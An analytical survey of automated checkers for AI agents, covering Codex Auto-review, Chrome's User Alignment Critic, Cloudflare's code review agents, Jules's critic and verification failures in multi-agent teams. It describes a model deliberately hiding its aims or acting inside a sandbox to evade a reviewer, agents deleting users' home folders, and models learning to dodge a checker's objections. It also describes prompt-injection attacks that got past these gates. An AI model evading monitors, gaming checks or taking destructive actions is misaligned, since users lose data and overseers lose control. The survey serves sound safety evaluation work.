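In March 2026, OpenAI tested the reviewer on real requests that its own staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The figure therefore measures how often the reviewer agreed with those users. If all the staff approvals were correct, the false rejection rate was 0.9%.

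The approval rate doesn't measure how much harm the reviewer missed. If all seven denials in the snapshot were correct and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, it probably approved about one more. If it catches only half, about seven of the 713 requests it approved were harmful. If all seven denials were mistakes, the snapshot can't be used to estimate how many harmful requests it missed.

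Another problem with measuring agreement with users is that users can approve commands carelessly, which Trębacz and colleagues give as one reason for building Auto-review. If a tired developer and the reviewer both approve a harmful command, their agreement counts as a success.

OpenAI measured catch rates separately, on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of the actions in the prompt-injection set, but that figure covers only three kinds of attack: running code from elsewhere, exposing secrets and uploading data. The rate was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough, and that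 researchers often agreed. Some of the test cases may have been poor, but discounting the missed ones can only raise the catch rate, unless the trivial cases that the reviewer caught are removed too.

On a third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench, the reviewer caught 96.1% of runs. The test counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, which is easier than rejecting the harmful one. With a false rejection rate of 0.9%, a run with fifty reviewed actions would have a 36% chance of at least one mistaken rejection.

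### What lies outside the reviewer's view

OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system ever to provide firm assurances.

OpenAI also warns against relying on the reviewer to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring for this, including of the agent's hidden reasoning. Because that reasoning is deliberately withheld from the reviewer, the reviewer may miss the only sign of a bad intention.

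The sandbox may do more than the reviewer to prevent honest mistakes. In July, Willison (2026) published a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This typically happened in Full Access mode, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. A sandbox that limits writing to the workspace would ordinarily block such a deletion, even if it seemed reasonable to the agent.

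### A critic that never reads the page

Untrusted text is a harder problem for a browser agent, because most of its job is reading web pages, and any page could contain instructions from an attacker. Chrome's agent uses Google's Gemini model to plan each step from the content of these pages. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini-based model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the planner proposes.

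Chrome's User Alignment Critic decides whether the planner's proposed action serves the user's stated goal. It sees only metadata describing the action, and no unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't fit the goal, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the planner, which can revise its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Parker claims that this design prevents a web page from poisoning the critic directly. A page can still influence the critic indirectly by misleading the planner, which reads the page and writes the proposal that the critic judges. The attacker's influence then has to pass through a much narrower channel, though how narrow depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker does not list.

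A related gate controls which sites the agent can use. Browsers separate websites by origin, roughly the site's address, so that one site cannot read another's data. An agent that moves between sites while the user is signed in could undo this separation by copying private data from one to another. Chrome's design therefore keeps two lists of origins for each task, one for sites the agent can only read and one for sites where it can also click and type. If the task is to collect a recipe from one site and order the ingredients from another, the agent only needs to read the recipe site.

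When the planner proposes a new origin, a version of the critic decides whether it is relevant to the task, again without reading web content. Chrome withholds embedded content from unrelated origins, such as advertisements, from the planner. An ordinary program also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an invented address could leak private data. At launch, however, Chrome tracked only the list of origins where the agent could act and had not yet implemented the separate list for reading that was in the design.

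Google has given no error rates for the critic in its main accounts of the system. Parker explains that Google measures how often automated attacks on test sites succeed and uses the results to guide its engineering, but gives no figures. Eight months later, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that the critic instantly vetoes an action if an attack tries to hijack the agent, but did not report how often it fails to do so or how often it vetoes something the user wanted. The critic's isolation from web content is a reason to expect it to resist manipulation, but does not show how well it judges actions.

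### The same purchase under both designs

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a toner cartridge for a particular printer, from the office's usual supplier, for under $60. The agent finds one for $54 and is about to order it. In Codex, assume the order goes through a connected shopping tool that requires approval. For browser use, OpenAI's documentation lists a visit to a new website as the trigger for review, so if the agent used a browser instead, the reviewer might approve the supplier's site and never see the order. In Chrome, assume the metadata name the site and the type of action but include none of the page's text.

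| What goes wrong | Codex Auto-review | Chrome's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent strays to an unrelated seller | Could notice from the request | Could notice from the site's address |
| Hidden instructions send the agent to that seller | Could notice, but may read the same instructions | Could notice, and does not read them |
| The cartridge fits a different printer | Could notice if the transcript includes the product details | Could not notice |
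| The order includes a monthly subscription | Could notice if the transcript includes the terms | Could not notice |
| The page wrongly states that the cartridge fits | Would probably believe it too | Could not notice |

The critic works best when the action itself is out of place, whether the planner made a mistake or an attacker misled it. It helps little when the agent takes the right kind of action on the wrong product. Auto-review may catch those errors if the evidence is in its transcript and is true.

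Chrome relies on the user to cover much of what the critic cannot judge. Parker writes that the agent will try to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. Berschadski describes human approval as a requirement for high-stakes actions. When the agent pauses, the office manager can look at the page and notice the wrong printer model or the subscription. Missing information is a bigger problem for Auto-review because its purpose is to avoid asking a person.

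### Context and isolation

There is good evidence that more context helps a checker. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a code reviewer caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole repository and run code. Auto mode's improvement after Apollo Research's attacks also supports this, because Anthropic had strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository was public.

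Yet Anthropic had also found that its classifier performed worse when it read the agent's prose and tool results. The two findings are compatible because the added material came from different sources. A program run by Anthropic reports whether a repository is public, and neither the agent nor a web page can easily change the answer. By contrast, the agent writes its own prose, and a tool result may contain text written by anyone.

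So who controls the context matters more than how much of it the checker sees. A checker that reads everything the working agent read can repeat the agent's mistake, as with the false statement about the cartridge, or follow the same hidden instructions. Reading none of it avoids both dangers, but the checker then has to accept whatever it cannot see. The best context is facts that the checker or a trusted program collects independently. Auto-review could collect more of them by using its read-only lookups more often.

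Isolation prevents the page from influencing Chrome's critic, but the critic and the planner may still misunderstand a user's request in the same way because both are built on Gemini.

### A comparison that Anthropic paid for

The closest available comparison of these designs comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which commissioned an outside testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code and Codex in their public versions as of 17 July 2026 (2.1.205 and 0.144.5). Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode, but 5.83%, or about 42, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

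Anthropic also published results without these gates. With Full Access, 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, or about 137. The Claude models resisted almost every attack even with permission checks off, so nearly all of the difference between the products was present before any checker intervened. The gate in Codex (the sandbox and Auto-review together) reduced successful attacks by about 69%. There is no meaningful equivalent figure for Auto mode, so the test cannot show which gate is better. Anthropic describes the results as mainly measuring the underlying models.

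Some of the test conditions did not clearly favour either side. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so they were new to all the tested models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at a high setting. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in either company's own browser extension. Attacks on the OpenAI model succeeded more often in browser tasks. The test did not include Chrome's critic.

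The result for Codex is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's catch rate of 99.3%. If the 42 successful attacks were among the 137 that would have succeeded with Full Access, about 31% got past the gate. One possible reason is that the attacks included financial fraud and credential phishing, which are outside the three categories used to calculate the 99.3%. Another is that some harmful browser actions never triggered a review. Anthropic's figures do not show whether the reviewer misjudged the successful attacks or Codex never submitted them for review.

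The zero also calls for caution, because ten attempts at the same scenario are not ten independent tests. If we count scenarios instead of attempts, zero out of 72 is compatible with as many as 4% of similar scenarios producing a success within ten tries.

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply or a repeat of the test. Its own April figures are also getting old, because they came from a reviewer running on GPT-5.4. That model was due to leave Codex on 31 August for users signed in with ChatGPT, according to *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of OpenAI's release notes. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that Codex had reached version 0.170.0 by 18 November. That release reserved part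 of the reviewer's context for selected results of code the agent had run, so OpenAI is still adjusting what its checker sees.

A later result for auto mode was much worse than the zero. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time. One successful attack does not give an overall error rate, but it shows that a test on 72 fixed scenarios is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can look for new attacks. In a few cases the agent noticed that harmful code was running and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

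## Cloudflare's code review agents: written standards at the point of merging

A code review agent judges a finished set of changes before it joins the main code, whereas Auto mode and Auto-review judge single actions, largely by what a user seems to have wanted. A company can write down in advance what the code review agent should enforce. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects websites, built a code review system of this kind for its own engineers. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the system works and gives figures for its first month.

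### The path of one merge request

Cloudflare keeps its code on GitLab, where a proposed change is called a merge request. Suppose an engineer submits one that changes 140 lines across six files of a Rust service. The new code reads a settings file and assumes the file is always valid.

A program first removes files that don't need review, such as lists of dependency versions and most machine-generated code. It then classifies the merge request by risk. A change of up to 10 lines gets a coordinator and one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets four agents, including the coordinator. Anything larger gets the full set of up to seven specialists. They cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering standards, and whether the project's instructions for coding agents are up to date. A change that touches more than 50 files, or any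 file whose path suggests it is related to security, gets the full set regardless of its length.

The example has 140 lines, so all the relevant specialists run. But size is only a rough guide to danger. A one-line change to an ordinary file can cause an outage, and only the general reviewer would check it.

Each specialist works in its own session and can open other files or search the code. Its instructions list what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer should report ways around a login check, passwords left in the code, and places where an attacker could inject commands. It should ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, the lack of extra defences where the main ones are adequate, and problems in code that the merge request doesn't affect. Cloudflare found these exclusions more valuable than anything else in the instructions.

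The specialists label a finding "critical" if it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, "warning" if it is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and "suggestion" if it is an improvement worth considering. In the example, the code quality reviewer might report that a line of code would let an invalid settings file crash the service, while the standards reviewer might report the same line for breaking a company rule.

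The coordinator runs on a stronger model than the specialists, except on the smallest changes. It merges the two reports of the crash into one, moves misfiled findings to the right category, and drops speculation, nitpicks and false alarms. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code. It then decides by a fixed rubric:

| What remains | Decision | Effect in GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approve, with comments if needed | Counts as an approval |
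| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments | Counts as an approval |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | Withdraws the system's earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | Blocks the merge |

The rubric favours approval, and a single warning in an otherwise clean merge request doesn't prevent it. The coordinator blocks the merge if it accepts that the settings file could bring down a production service, but if it wrongly dismisses the finding as speculation, the defect is merged even though two specialists caught it. The second stage of auto mode can also wrongly dismiss a problem that was caught earlier.

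When the engineer uploads a fix, the system reviews the merge request again with access to its earlier findings. It closes those the engineer has fixed and repeats the rest. If the engineer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", it treats the finding as resolved. If the engineer disagrees and gives a reason, the coordinator either accepts the reason or argues back.

### From a standard to a verdict

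In Cloudflare's first, much simpler attempt, engineers gave a model the changed lines and a loosely written prompt to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to "consider adding error handling" to functions that already had it.

Cloudflare adopted a narrower rule after a global outage on 18 November 2025, in which a Rust service had called `.unwrap()`. This call takes the result of an operation that may have failed and crashes the program if it did. The rule bans `.unwrap()` everywhere except in tests and build scripts. A reviewer only has to find the call and check what kind of file it is in, without judging what makes error handling good in general. The engineer can confirm the finding by looking at one line.

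The narrow rule forbids some harmless calls and misses the same mistake in another form. On 5 December, code in a different language, Lua, caused a second outage by using an object that didn't exist. Cloudflare therefore also has a broad rule requiring services to check, before processing anything, that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. Applying this rule takes judgement about which systems matter and what to expect of them.

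Cloudflare claims that enforcing these rules earlier would have blocked the merge requests that caused both outages. This is plausible for the first, since even a simple text search would have found the call. For the second, the model would have had to notice a missing check.

Both rules belong to the Codex, Cloudflare's collection of engineering standards, which is unrelated to OpenAI's coding agent. According to Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, an employee proposes a document, colleagues comment on it over several rounds, and the owner of that area approves it. The Codex has more than 60 documents, too many to put into every prompt, so an agent extracts each requirement as a short record with a permanent identifier and a level, SHOULD or MUST. The code reviewer works from these records and opens the full document only when it needs more context.

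According to Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026), a finding based on the Codex cites the rule behind it. An engineer who disagrees can then dispute a company standard that has a named owner, rather than a model's opinion.

After a standard is approved, the reviewer at first only makes recommendations from it. Once a separate decision is made to enforce the standard, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge, depending on severity, if a change breaks one of its MUST requirements. The delay gives teams time to adapt, and could also show how often a rule wrongly flags code before it holds up work.

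Engineers complained that even correct findings took minutes to arrive. For rules that a program can check, Cloudflare has started to supply linters, which search code for known patterns and return results in milliseconds. The first was for TypeScript, and Cloudflare is working on one for Rust, where the `.unwrap()` rule would be an obvious candidate.

By August 2026 the reviewer had flagged nearly 230,000 violations of the Codex, and almost 16,000 of them (7%) had led it to withhold approval. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards Into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) also counts these as withheld approvals, but Reimann's introduction describes them as 16,000 blocked merges, which is a stronger claim. One merge request can contain several violations, so fewer merge requests may have been affected.

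### Overrides and failed model calls

A human reviewer can overrule the system by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the agents found. Cloudflare built this override for urgent fixes. The system looks for the comment before it starts a review, so the override works even when the models are unavailable. The system also records every use of the override.

Model calls fail regularly when seven run at once. If a provider is overloaded, the system switches to an older model of the same family, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.6, and tries the newer one again after two minutes. It does not switch if the login details are wrong or the input is too long, because another model would have the same problem. Most specialists have five minutes to finish and the whole group has 25, but the system stops a specialist that produces nothing for 60 seconds.

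Cloudflare does not explain how the coordinator treats a report that never arrives. If the coordinator counts a missing security report as "no findings", it could approve a merge request that had no security review, and the result would look the same as one that passed the review. Codex Auto-review avoids this by refusing an action when the review itself fails.

### What a month of figures measures

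Cloudflare's figures cover 10 March to 9 April 2026:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reviews | 131,246, on 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories |
| Reviews per merge request | 2.7 |
| Findings | 159,103, or about 1.2 per review |
| Time per review | Median 3 min 39 s; 99% took no more than 10 min 21 s |
| Cost per review | Mean $1.19, median $0.98; 99% cost no more than $4.45 |
| Mean cost by size of review | $0.20 for the smallest, $0.67 for the middle, $1.68 for the full set |
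| Text processed | About 120 billion tokens, with 85.7% of input reused from a cache |
| Overrides | 288, or 0.6% of merge requests |

At these prices, each merge request cost about $3.25 to review, and the whole month cost about $156,000. These figures exclude one model, Kimi K2.5, which Cloudflare runs on its own machines and counts as free.

Cloudflare's breakdown of the findings by specialist adds up to 145,207, nearly 14,000 fewer than the stated total. About 5% were critical, 40% were warnings and 55% were suggestions. Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in the breakdown the code quality reviewer's share was 8.6%.

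These figures measure activity, speed and cost, not accuracy, and a reviewer that was usually wrong could produce the same ones. Cloudflare claims "impressive accuracy" but does not report what share of findings were correct or how many defects the system missed. The reviewer produces few findings per review, as Cloudflare intended, but this does not show that they are correct. The count of defects is also uncertain, because each new review repeats unfixed findings and the total may include the repeats.

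The override rate comes closest to measuring false rejections, but most merge requests probably gave nobody a reason to override anything. Comparing overrides with blocked merge requests would be more useful, but the April figures do not include the number of blocks. If there were 2,000 blocks and every override followed one, engineers overrode 14% of them. Some of the 288 overrides may have been for urgent fixes rather than wrong findings, but the count also leaves out findings that engineers dismissed by replying "won't fix".

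### Why OpenAI accepts missed defects

Cloudflare wanted its reviewer to report few findings because it expected developers to ignore one that produced many speculative warnings. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its own code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they had accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to get higher precision, the share of comments that are correct. They argue that developers will bypass a noisy checker, however good it is technically.

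They treat each comment as a bet. A comment is worth making if this is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a real bug now saves 60 minutes later, checking a review comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of damage through distraction and lost trust. A comment reporting a bug is then worth making only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A style comment that saves two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes 10.

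Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code and realizing only after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. If every check took an hour, a comment would have to save more than an hour to be worth making.

The formula covers one comment at a time, but false alarms also affect how engineers treat later comments. For example, a reviewer that catches 80% of defects but raises so many false alarms that engineers act on only 30% of its correct findings would prevent 24% of defects. A quieter reviewer that catches only 50% would prevent 45% if engineers acted on 90% of its correct findings. Blocking a merge makes a finding harder to ignore, but engineers can still override the block or press for the gate's removal.

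In training, OpenAI instead gives priority to catching as many errors as possible, because an overly sensitive automatic check wastes no developer's time there. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one checker for both jobs.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code. These rates measure accuracy better than Cloudflare's counts do, but an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. The lower rate on agent-written code could mean that the comments were worse, or that people cared less about code they had not written. The agent and the reviewer also use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems.

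Evidence from outside these companies suggests that developers ignore many comments without arguing. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 54,700 comments by review agents on open-source Python projects. Developers left about 29% unresolved and replied to only 7% of those. In a sample of 470 replies, the most common reasons for not resolving a comment were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had made the choice on purpose. Developers may have fixed the problems raised in some of the unanswered comments without marking them as resolved.

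However, most developers still read AI comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, found that 89% check whether the comments are valid. If they do so as often as they report, false alarms still take up their time.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) goes further and links noise to abandoned pull requests. Developers merged 45% of the pull requests that only review bots had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only humans had. In 60% of the abandoned bot-only cases, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords for serious problems. But the researchers did not measure noise in the merged pull requests, so they cannot tell whether the abandoned ones had more of it. The gap in merge rates may also arise because people don't bother to review changes they don't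 want.

### Jules and false alarms that reach an agent

In *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025) describe the first version of the critic in Google's coding agent Jules. When Jules finishes a patch, the critic reads it together with its description and makes an overall judgement in a single pass. The critic doesn't fix the patch itself. Jules revises it and the critic reads it again, and the user sees the code only after the critic has no further objections.

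The critic can raise more false alarms than Cloudflare's reviewer because users never have to read them. But they can still make the patch worse. An engineer can recognise a false alarm and reply "won't fix", while an agent that must satisfy the critic may change code that already worked.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) works out when such interference pays. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent would fail on its own, *r* the share of those failures that the critic's intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Success improves by *p·r* and falls by (1−*p*)·*d*, so the critic helps only if

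*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

If a critic rescues 30% of failures and ruins 10% of successes, it helps only when the agent fails more than a quarter of its tasks. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks would gain 3 percentage points and lose 9. The paper studies critics that interrupt an agent partway through a task, which may be more disruptive than reviewing a finished patch, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

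Google has not published the critic's error rates. In January 2026 it added a second critic, which reviews Jules's plans when no human will. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, an agent that failed 20% of its tasks before would now fail about 18%. Unlike Cloudflare's counts, this figure measures results, including any harm from false alarms. Google does not describe how it made the comparison.

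A multi-agent system can end up ignoring a gate that raises too many false alarms, even though agents don't tire of them as engineers do. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the plan checker rejected every plan until the retry limit ran out, and the system carried on without a plan. Training a model against a checker can have a more lasting effect. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy a checker may write overcautious or stylised code, and they watch for signs that it is learning to avoid the checker's objections without writing better code.

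When a reviewer makes few comments, people may take a clean review as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz has already seen developers at OpenAI start to rely on clean reviews in this way, even though the reviewer is designed to omit some suspected defects to limit false alarms.

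## Software teams of agents whose reviewers pass broken work

Cloudflare's reviewers check changes to software that the company already runs, whereas the agents in ChatDev build a whole program from a short request. ChatDev is a research system that imitates a small software company. Its agents play roles such as programmer, reviewer, tester and chief technology officer (CTO), and they take the work from design through coding to testing. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a ChatDev team that was asked for a chess game. The program passed the team's own review but broke the rules of chess.

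The review had established only that the code compiled. A program in which bishops move like rooks would also compile. To find such an error, an agent would have had to run the program, try an illegal move and compare the result with the publicly available rules of chess. No agent did this, so the reviewer's verdict covered a different requirement from the one the user cared about.

Tests do not solve the problem if they are too narrow. In another chess example from the same study, the tests covered the rules for only some of the pieces, so every test would still have passed if there had been a bug in the rules for the other pieces.

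### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read an initial set of about 150 traces and derived the categories from them. They revised the definitions until annotators working separately agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled the larger collection. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, so the shares below depend partly on a model's judgement.

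The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Faults in the system's design, such as agents repeating finished steps or disobeying the task description, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another has told it, made up 32.3%. The remaining 23.5% were failures of verification:

| Failure | Definition | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The agents stop before they have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives | 6.2% |
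| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checks that the result needs | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agents check something important but fail to validate it properly | 9.1% |

The chess game belongs in the second row because a longer list of checks could have caught the problem. A reviewer that examines the right thing but misjudges it needs better evidence or a better model instead.

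These shares describe how failures divide into categories, so they cannot be converted into a false acceptance rate, which is how often a reviewer accepts bad work. They also understate how many failures a good final check could prevent. If a programmer agent disobeys the user's description, the taxonomy counts this as a design fault, but a reviewer that compared the program with the description could have stopped it.

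Cemri and colleagues tried to repair ChatDev, and its success rate on 32 small programming tasks rose from 25.0% (8 tasks) to 40.6% (13 tasks). In their main text, they attribute the gain to a new check of the program against the overall goal. In an appendix, they attribute it to a workflow change that makes the team loop until the CTO agent confirms that every review comment has been dealt with. The first change gives the reviewer a better standard, and the second stops the team from finishing while an objection is open. The experiment cannot show which change mattered. It is also small enough that, even if the changes had done nothing, two independent sets of 32 runs would differ by five or more solved tasks about a fifth of the time.

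The study used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations and the open models Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. The share of each kind of failure may be quite different today, but the same kinds still occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches its own case studies to the taxonomy. In one, a chain of agents produced a confident probability even though the later agents had never checked whether the evidence they received had any substance.

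### Error amplification with and without a coordinator

A team can include a checker as part of its structure instead of adding a reviewer at the end. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used nine models, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each design the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

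In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns the work and reviews the results before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents talk to each other.

The study's best-known figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the text in the execution traces, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures cause. A factor of 17.2 does not mean that a team produces 17 times as many wrong results, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails 43% of its tasks. The study also reports a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about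 1.1 to 1.3.

The failure rates themselves are more useful. Those below follow from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report for four of their six benchmarks:

| Share of tasks failed | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% | 37% | 39% |
| Workplace tasks | 37% | 44% | 38% | 34% |
| Web browsing | 68% | 79% | 68% | 65% |
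| Planning in Minecraft | 43% | 83% | 72% | 67% |

Centralised teams failed less often than independent ones on all four, which fits the claim that a coordinator intercepts errors. But decentralised teams, which have no coordinator, did even better on three of the four. On a fifth benchmark, of command-line tasks, independent teams did 2% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19% worse, although each configuration ran only 20 tasks.

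The comparison also does not isolate the effect of checking, because the coordinator divides up the work as well as reviewing it. In the planning tasks, dividing the work was itself harmful. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages about those jobs used up the team's budget.

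Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results, and debate still helped on the workplace tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The pattern does hold on their software benchmark, where agents try to fix real problems reported on GitHub. All four kinds of team had success rates 2% to 15% lower, in relative terms, than a single agent's. A coordinator's review therefore has to prevent enough errors to offset the harm from the coordination that comes with it.

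### Finding the step that went wrong

When a final check rejects a program, the team needs to know which part to redo, but the original error may have spread by then. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents later adopted it. In chain workflows such as MetaGPT, another simulated software company, the count rose with each step. The trace then shows several agents repeating the error, most of them only because they accepted what they received.

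Responsibility can also be hard to assign in principle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a failure that begins when an agent retrieves outdated information, which leads to a plausible but wrong plan. Another agent follows the plan faithfully and writes faulty code, and the checker notices the problem late. In other cases no agent is at fault, because a missing software package or a badly built test has made correct work look wrong.

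*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether models can find the decisive step in a failure. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions requiring web searches, files and other tools. An algorithm generated all the systems except Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

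The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would turn the failed run into a success, assuming that the later steps are also corrected. Suppose an agent makes a slip at step 3, the team recovers, and a different mistake ruins the task at step 20. Correcting step 3 and everything after it would make the run succeed, so the harmless slip counts as decisive. The human annotators avoided this by judging which mistakes were severe enough to cause the failure, but that judgement can be subjective.

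Annotating the failures was also slow, taking three experts about 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They had to follow each agent's reasoning, and sometimes visit the same websites, to tell whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

GPT-4o then tried the task in three ways. When it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, it named the right step in 14.2% of cases, the best of the three results, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. Reading the whole log at once was the best way to identify the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct, but was worse than guessing at finding the step. The model needed the wider context to identify the agent, but could not find the exact step in so much text. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods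 almost never found the right step.

An approximate answer may be enough for a developer who will read that part of the log anyway. In the Magentic-One runs, the whole-log method picked a step within five of the correct one 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault across those runs. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve, even though the individual diagnoses were unreliable.

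The 14.2% is a historical baseline from a model long since superseded. Researchers still study the problem with the same measures, as in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The best later result, from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, is for an easier version of the task. The strongest of four automated judges reached a kappa of 0.76 against human labels, but these labels gave the category of a failure, not the step where it began. A team that knows its failure was "a planning error" still has to find the plan that caused it. The same work recommends keeping a model's proposed diagnosis separate from one that a person has signed, and leaving the cause unresolved if the evidence fits several explanations.

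If a team blames the wrong step, it redoes sound work and leaves the error in place, so the final check may reject the program again for the same reason. This is one argument for placing checks between the steps of a workflow.

### Objections that nobody has to act on

Sometimes an agent finds the error in time, but the team still delivers the wrong result. Cemri and colleagues include a trace in which one agent acknowledges another's correct answer and then ignores it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in 3,211 team discussions that ended in a wrong answer, on tasks including medicine, finance, ethics and programming.

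In most of the discussions, the agents first answered separately. They then saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own for up to five rounds. A discussion ended when all the agents agreed, so an answer could pass this gate without any of them having checked the evidence.

Pitre and colleagues found what they call premature consensus, where agents agree before properly examining the answer, in 59.6% of the failed discussions. In 62.1%, the team kept a wrong understanding of the question even after a correction. Many discussions had both faults. After agreeing prematurely, agents later ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, about 1.6 times as often as in comparable discussions without early agreement.

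Premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed discussions and 20% of 500 successful ones, after adjustment for the mix of tasks, while errors of reasoning appeared in 35% of both. The comparison may overstate the effect of premature consensus on the outcome, because the model that labelled the failures was told that they had failed, while the one that labelled the successes was not told the outcome. A model that has been told an answer is wrong can more easily conclude that the agents accepted it too soon.

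Another analysis in the study supports this suspicion. For a smaller set of 304 discussions, half of them correct, Pitre and colleagues used a labeller that was not shown the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect discussions. The definition of premature consensus was slightly stricter here, so the two results are not directly comparable, but early agreement may be much less of a warning sign than the first comparison suggests. A team that agrees without checking can still be right, but it loses the chance to find out if it is wrong.

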